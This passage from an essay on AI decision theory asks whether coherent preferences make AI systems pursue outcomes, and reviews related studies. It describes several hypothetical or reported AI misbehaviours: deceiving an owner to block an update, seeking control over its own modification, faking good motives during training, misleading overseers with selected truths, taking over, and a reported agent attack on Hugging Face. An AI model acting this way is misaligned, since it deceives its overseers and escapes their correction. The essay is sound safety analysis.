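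| Avoid lies, especially now (10 for a lie today, 1 for other days) | 1 against 5: plan to lie | 10 against 5: refuse |
| Do not choose to lie (10 for a chosen lie, 1 for a lie the update causes) | 10 against 5: plan to refuse | 10 against 5: refuse |

All four are coherent on any given day, because that day's costs determine a single ranking of the outcomes. They differ in what they lead the AI to do and in whether its plans last.

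"Minimize my lies" is a goal about outcomes. An AI with this goal wants the final count to be low, and its ranking of the two options never changes. It will therefore deceive its owner to stop the update, even if the owner gave it the goal to keep it honest. It might also try to control who can modify it, since any future change could make it lie more.

An AI that wants only to avoid lying now will refuse to lie on Monday when Monday comes. It never reverses a preference about lies, because it doesn't care about lies on other days. But its plans can conflict once it wants something else as well. Suppose it treats a lie today as being as bad as losing $1,000. On Sunday, someone offers to pay it $100 if it lies on Friday, under a contract with a $5 signing fee and a $50 penalty for backing out. The AI signs, because on Sunday it doesn't mind lying on Friday. On Friday it would rather pay the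 penalty than lie, so it ends up $55 poorer. If it had foreseen this, it wouldn't have signed.

The preference "avoid lies, especially now" produces the conflict even when only lies are at stake. On Sunday, the AI would pay to ensure that it lies on Monday, and on Monday it would pay to avoid telling that lie.

The argument that reflection favours outcomes is correct for two preferences: avoiding lies "especially now" and wanting only not to lie now. Like short-sighted agents, AIs with these preferences want their later selves to share their present priorities. On Sunday, the first AI gives every future lie a penalty of 1. If it makes those penalties permanent, it becomes an AI that minimizes its lies. The second AI gives future lies no penalty, so on Sunday it would gladly remove the rule against lying from its later selves and let them earn the $100.

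It fails for the AI that prefers not to choose to lie, because the penalty this AI assigns to a lie depends on the kind of lie and not on the date. On Sunday it wants its Monday self to refuse to lie, so it has a reason to keep the preference. It also has a mild reason to stop the update by honest means. If it expected to choose the five later lies freely, their penalties would total 50, and it would lie on Monday to prevent them. But an AI that strongly prefers not to choose to lie has little reason to expect that it would freely choose those lies.

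Philosophers disagree about whether a person should violate someone's rights to prevent herself from committing more such violations. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) considers someone who can kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. It points out that making each person responsible for their own killings isn't enough to settle what she should do, since all six would be hers. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One’s Own Rights Violations* (2021) argues from consistency over time that people should minimize their own violations.

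Steuwer takes another approach in *Constraints, You, and Your Victims*, arguing that the relation between an agent and its would-be victims can explain why the agent isn't permitted to commit one violation to avoid committing more. In the shop, the AI would be deceiving its owner to avoid deceiving five customers, and the owner could still complain about being deceived. An AI that cared about this relation wouldn't treat its lies as interchangeable.

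### Safety through refusal

Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* bases a case for safety on preferences about conduct. It responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that training will give AI systems strange drives that lead to catastrophe as the systems become more powerful. Carlsmith agrees that an AI's drives may well be strange, and that a system with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless future if it pursued them hard enough.

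But Carlsmith doesn't think developers should build systems with goals like that. He wants AI systems that follow instructions safely, and he thinks their most important motives will be motives to reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or taking control. Even an AI with perfect long-term goals might take over the world to achieve them. An AI's reasons for rejecting takeover can be odd, as long as it rejects every real opportunity it gets. He compares such an AI to an image classifier that processes images differently from people and can be fooled by some specially altered pictures, but is still reliable enough to use.

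He divides the relevant motives into how satisfied an AI is with its best safe option, how much it wants the power it could gain, how much it fears failing, and how averse it is to the act itself. Suppose an AI values the safe option at 60, a successful takeover at 100, and a failed one at 0. With a 50% chance of success, the attempt is worth 50, so the AI doesn't try. If the AI becomes more capable and its chance rises to 90%, the attempt is worth 90, and fear of failure no longer holds it back. But if the AI also dislikes the act itself by 50, the attempt is worth only 40. Even if success were certain, the attempt would be worth only 50, which is still less than the safe option.

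Carlsmith admits this leaves several problems unsolved. An AI that also has long-term goals may look for the nearest strategy that its rules don't block. For example, if it won't lie to the people overseeing it, it might mislead them with carefully chosen truths. It might also pretend to have the right motives during training, or have them but apply them in unexpected ways in new situations. This last problem is harder if the motives are strange, because people can't easily predict how the AI will apply them.

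He is most hopeful about AI systems of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AI smarter than people. His claim is therefore easier to defend than the claim that preferences about conduct last forever. Developers would need these preferences to last only through the situations that the intermediate systems meet, and only until the developers found something better.

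### Trained habits or a search for results

The argument about reflection assumes that an AI will reason from its goals to whatever achieves them. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, questions this. He rejects the idea that AI models must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, and says Anthropic's researchers have found them to be far more psychologically complex.

In a 2026 online discussion, a critic of his essay argued that seeking power is useful in economics, biology, computer security and many other competitive settings, whatever today's AI models are like. The critic thought a system that never sought power wouldn't be powerful enough for the most ambitious jobs, and that even if it were, somebody else could probably build a stronger system that did seek power.

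Someone defending Amodei distinguished two ways for an AI to write software. A consequentialist reasoner looks for the actions most likely to get the software written, and may notice that taking over the world is one of them. An AI with "shaped cognition" has learned to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It could follow the argument for taking over the world, and even find it sound, without being motivated to act on it.

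People do both, and nobody could have put astronauts on the Moon without working backwards from the result. But the defender pointed to research on expertise, which suggests that in established fields, novices reason everything out and make mistakes, while experts see at once what to do. The critic didn't think it mattered that people often reason badly about consequences, and recommended looking at fierce, open-ended competition instead.

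The critic is right that some plans for gaining power would work whether or not any AI thinks of them, but that doesn't show that a particular AI will look for them. The defender's distinction explains how it might not, though the two kinds of thinking are hard to separate. As the defender acknowledged, experts also reason about consequences in small ways, and people who reason from consequences rely on habit to decide which plans to consider. A system that has to solve new and difficult problems will probably need to reason more about consequences. The attack on Hugging Face also shows that training doesn't always produce habits that keep an AI within bounds. The defender didn't think the argument was strong enough to justify the risk of building a generally intelligent AI.

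### Values that keep changing

An AI's preferences might also never settle into a fixed set. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a 2023 LessWrong post by DragonGod, objects that many accounts of AI risk assume systems that maximize expected utility and have final goals that never change. DragonGod calls this "strong coherence" and points out that no human or other animal has it. The post argues that strong coherence is unlikely to emerge from training neural networks and may even be "anti-natural" to general intelligence.

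People's preferences change over time, and different ones become stronger in different situations. DragonGod doesn't think this is necessarily a mistake that reflection should correct. A person can be playful with their children and strict with their accountant without having to decide which is their real character.

In the post's discussion, a critic answered that a system that generates plans and picks the best one for a fixed goal makes perfect sense in theory. DragonGod replied that instrumental convergence itself needs rethinking. Under a companion question, *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?*, a commenter suggested that an agent with changing values must have some process that creates and edits them to suit its situation. That process might count as the agent's permanent goal, especially as the agent becomes more powerful.

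This is possible, but a process can shape an agent's values without being something the agent wants. Someone may come to like a food because it relieved their hunger, without having any part of that process as a goal. The human example is better evidence that intelligence doesn't require a fixed utility function than that a much more capable AI would lack one. Such an AI might be able to rewrite its own values deliberately, which few people can do.

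An AI that expected its values to change would often have a reason to prevent it, because its later self might stop pursuing what it wants now. People sometimes have this reason too, but often let their values change. A student may expect university to change her politics and enrol anyway, because she would rather be persuaded by good arguments than protect the opinions she has. An AI could have a similar preference about how its values change, and that preference would also have to survive its reflection.

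## Do coherence and goal pursuit rise together in today's AI systems?

More capable language models state more coherent preferences than weaker ones, but there is little evidence that coherence makes them pursue outcomes more. Some researchers ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, some check whether it behaves the same way each time it attempts a task, and others measure how hard it works toward a goal that someone gives it. A model could score high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, it could state coherent preferences but put little effort into the goal it is given.

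### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested the stated preferences of 23 language models, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each question asked a model which of two states of the world, labelled A and B, it would prefer, and the model could answer only with a letter. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

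Models don't always give the same answer, so the fitted utility function has to allow for some randomness. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1, a pet parrot has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should then pick the kayak with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues tested how well the fitted averages and variances predicted the model's other choices. If the model's preferences were often circular, no set of averages could predict its choices well.

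The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% if each preference were decided by a coin toss. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. This held even when the question didn't state the probabilities, as with an election that any of several candidates might win.

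This is good evidence that larger models' answers come closer to satisfying the axioms. It doesn't answer Shah's objection, though, because the models were asked to compare states of the world. A model that cared mostly about its own conduct would still have had to rank things such as kayaks and poverty rates.

### Means, ends and delays

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some states as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20%. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the starting states should be worth 7 and 2. Larger models' utilities came closer to this kind of pattern, and the pattern disappeared when the experimenters substituted unrealistic probabilities.

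These results show that larger models consider how one outcome leads to another when they rank outcomes. Planning requires this, but a model can do it without trying to bring anything about, just as someone with no exams to take can still tell you that studying is better than not studying.

In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions. But a model that names a painting is only stating a preference, since it doesn't have to do anything to save the painting.

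The results on delayed rewards complicate the claim that larger models are more coherent. When models chose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later, hyperbolic discounting fitted the larger models' choices better and exponential discounting fitted them worse. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that hyperbolic discounters give considerable weight to the distant future, but they also tend to abandon their plans. If larger models acted on these answers, they might therefore be less consistent over time than smaller ones, even though their other preferences form fewer cycles.

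### When the question changes

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model's judgments can vary with context and framing, so they average over the order of the options. But averaging can hide the problem, because a model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time and appear to be indifferent. A critic could say that it has no preference between the outcomes at all, only a habit of choosing the first option.

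The form of the question can also affect a model's answers. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet it may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly. These answers can't both reliably predict what it would do.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compare the principles that models state with their choices in more detailed scenarios. For example, they reword a choice between medical programmes to see whether a model's decision depends on how the question describes the people saved. A model could remain technically coherent by treating each wording as a different outcome, as Maurice did with his two ways of staying at home. But we would then learn much less from its answers about how it values people's lives.

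Asking a model for amounts tests its coherence more strictly than asking for choices. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested relationships like this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. The models were judging another person's preferences rather than their own, so this doesn't contradict *Utility Engineering*. The result does show that models can be inconsistent about values even when they are only doing arithmetic with them.

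### Do models act on what they prefer?

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models perform the tasks they chose instead of only stating their preferences. The models tended to prefer technical jobs over real estate work, and explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

This comes closer to showing that coherence and motivation rise together. But a preference for explaining concepts is about the model's own conduct, so strengthening that preference wouldn't make the model pursue outcomes more.

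A more direct test is to offer a model something it prefers and see whether it tries harder. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) did this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about matters such as saving lives in different countries. The utilities predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fit, so the stated preferences were highly coherent.

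The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version this was an outcome the model ranked highly, and in the other it was one the model ranked low. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised. For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman changed the prompt in other ways too:

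| Version tested | Compared with | How often judges preferred the tested version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome the model ranks highly | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea to make a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the models' work, even when the gap in utility was large. A plea for effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so they could have done better. Letting them reason before writing essays didn't change the result.

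This is the strongest evidence here against treating coherent answers as a sign of goals. But the models may have treated the sponsor as fictional, and a person who thought the competition was fictional wouldn't work harder for the prize, however much they wanted it. The harmful outcomes did affect quality, so the models didn't entirely disregard the sponsor's promise, but this may have been a trained reaction to harmful words. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the latest frontier models.

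Other results are mixed. According to Zhou and Ackerman, earlier work by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task leads to a donation, models' persistence depends on who receives the money. If models persist longer for recipients they prefer, their preferences would be acting as the kind of incentive that Zhou and Ackerman didn't find.

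### Consistency from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency of behaviour. They asked whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that don't serve any goal. They had models attempt each task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

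Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much the answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what Hägele and colleagues call "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer to a question is 10:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share due to variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
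| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 9 or 11, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A model can therefore make much smaller errors and still get the highest possible incoherence score, as in the last row.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, each with a suitable version of the measure. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The share of error due to variance rose on questions where models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent than the shorter ones but about equally accurate.

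*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument may make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one can. That would be a fact about the questions, not evidence that reasoning makes models inconsistent. The experimenters also found that giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share of error due to variance for every model except Sonnet 4, which casts doubt on a simple causal link between longer reasoning and inconsistency.

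The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, and the results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

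RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of error due to variance fell on four of five groups of questions. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the "Hot Mess" study, replied that two of its three main comparisons clearly link intelligence with less consistent errors. One was the experiment with small networks. The other was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals and organizations by intelligence and coherence. The survey is evidence about people's impressions more than about AI systems.

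### Consistent answers and coherent preferences

Error-incoherence only partly overlaps with incoherence in decision theory. An agent that strictly prefers one option to another should pick it every time it faces the same choice, so varying choices can be a sign of conflicting preferences. But the agent that trades apples, bananas and cherries in a circle may make the same trades every time, in which case its variance is zero and a trader can still take its money. And an agent that is indifferent between two options can choose by tossing a coin without violating any axiom.

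The measure also scores a system against a target that someone else chooses. RobertM complained that a rock would count as extremely coherent, and Sohl-Dickstein replied that the rock has no score until someone specifies what it should achieve. Shah's twitching robot has no score without a target either, whereas whether an agent can be money-pumped depends only on its own preferences. In the comments on RobertM's post, a member of the research team agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

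A system can also make consistent errors without pursuing a goal. RobertM points out that the smallest networks in the imitation experiment failed consistently because they lacked the ability to do better. Another critic argues in *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* that the scattered errors also have several causes, which need different remedies.

Sohl-Dickstein still thinks we would be safer if most errors came from variance, because an unwanted goal would then be less likely to persist across copies of a system. This seems right for copies that work separately. But the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents cooperated, suggests that copies that can exchange messages may settle on the same unwanted plan. Averaging over separate attempts could fail to reveal this.

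### Effort toward a given goal

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Shah was one of the authors. They define goal-directedness, for a goal stated in the prompt, as:

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

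Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives towers averaging 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and its actual towers average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A less able model whose best possible average was 17 cm would score 1 with the same towers.

To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of the task separately. For the tower, it had to estimate a block's height from noisy measurements, which it could repeat any number of times. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated heights as well during the full task as it did in the separate test. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while the environment changed the model's actions at random or showed it distracting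 passages from Wikipedia.

Eight models took these tests in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task, and most didn't use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but didn't eliminate the shortfall.

The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness across tasks and in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. It was only weakly related to ability. GPT-4o, for example, was nearly perfect at carrying out a given building plan, but did no better than other models when it also had to make the plan.

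The method assumes that models perform as well as they can on the small tasks. If they don't, it underestimates their ability and makes them look more goal-directed on the large ones. It also measures only how well they pursue the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing another goal from its training, such as finishing quickly.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues proposed an earlier measure, closer to Fernandez's proposal, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues some goal. They avoid Shah's trivial utility function by allowing goals that depend only on chosen features of the world and not on the system's own actions. A robot that twitches but never moves the furniture would therefore score zero for goals about furniture. They tested the measure in small simulated environments.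 Everitt, who worked on both studies, and his co-authors on the later one object that measures like this don't separate effort from ability, so a chess player who tries hard but plays badly could get a low score.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether an agent kept pursuing its goal when its surroundings changed. The agent coped well with changes that left its task equally difficult, and with tasks that required it to achieve something else first, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. These results are partial evidence of outcome-seeking.

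### What would show a link?

Larger models in *Utility Engineering* were both more coherent and more likely to name their highest-utility option. However, they were also more capable, which could explain both results. A better test would compare models of similar ability, checking whether those that answer one set of questions more coherently also try harder to bring about outcomes they prefer in unrelated tasks. Zhou and Ackerman's seven models are too similar in coherence for this test, with average scores all between 93% and 96%.

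An experiment that changed coherence directly would be more convincing. Researchers could train one copy of a model to resolve conflicts among its stated preferences, and give another copy the same amount of training on something else. They would then block the usual way of reaching an outcome that both copies prefer. Grace predicts that resolving such conflicts makes agents more outcome-seeking. Her prediction would gain support if the first copy looked for another way more often than the second. It would lose support if the first copy only became more consistent in its answers to questions.

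Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with those choices rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. After training, the model named its highest-utility option in 30.0% of open questions, down from 36.6%. But they were changing what the model preferred, not removing conflicts among its existing preferences. None of the studies described here made either of the comparisons that would test for a link between coherence and goal pursuit.
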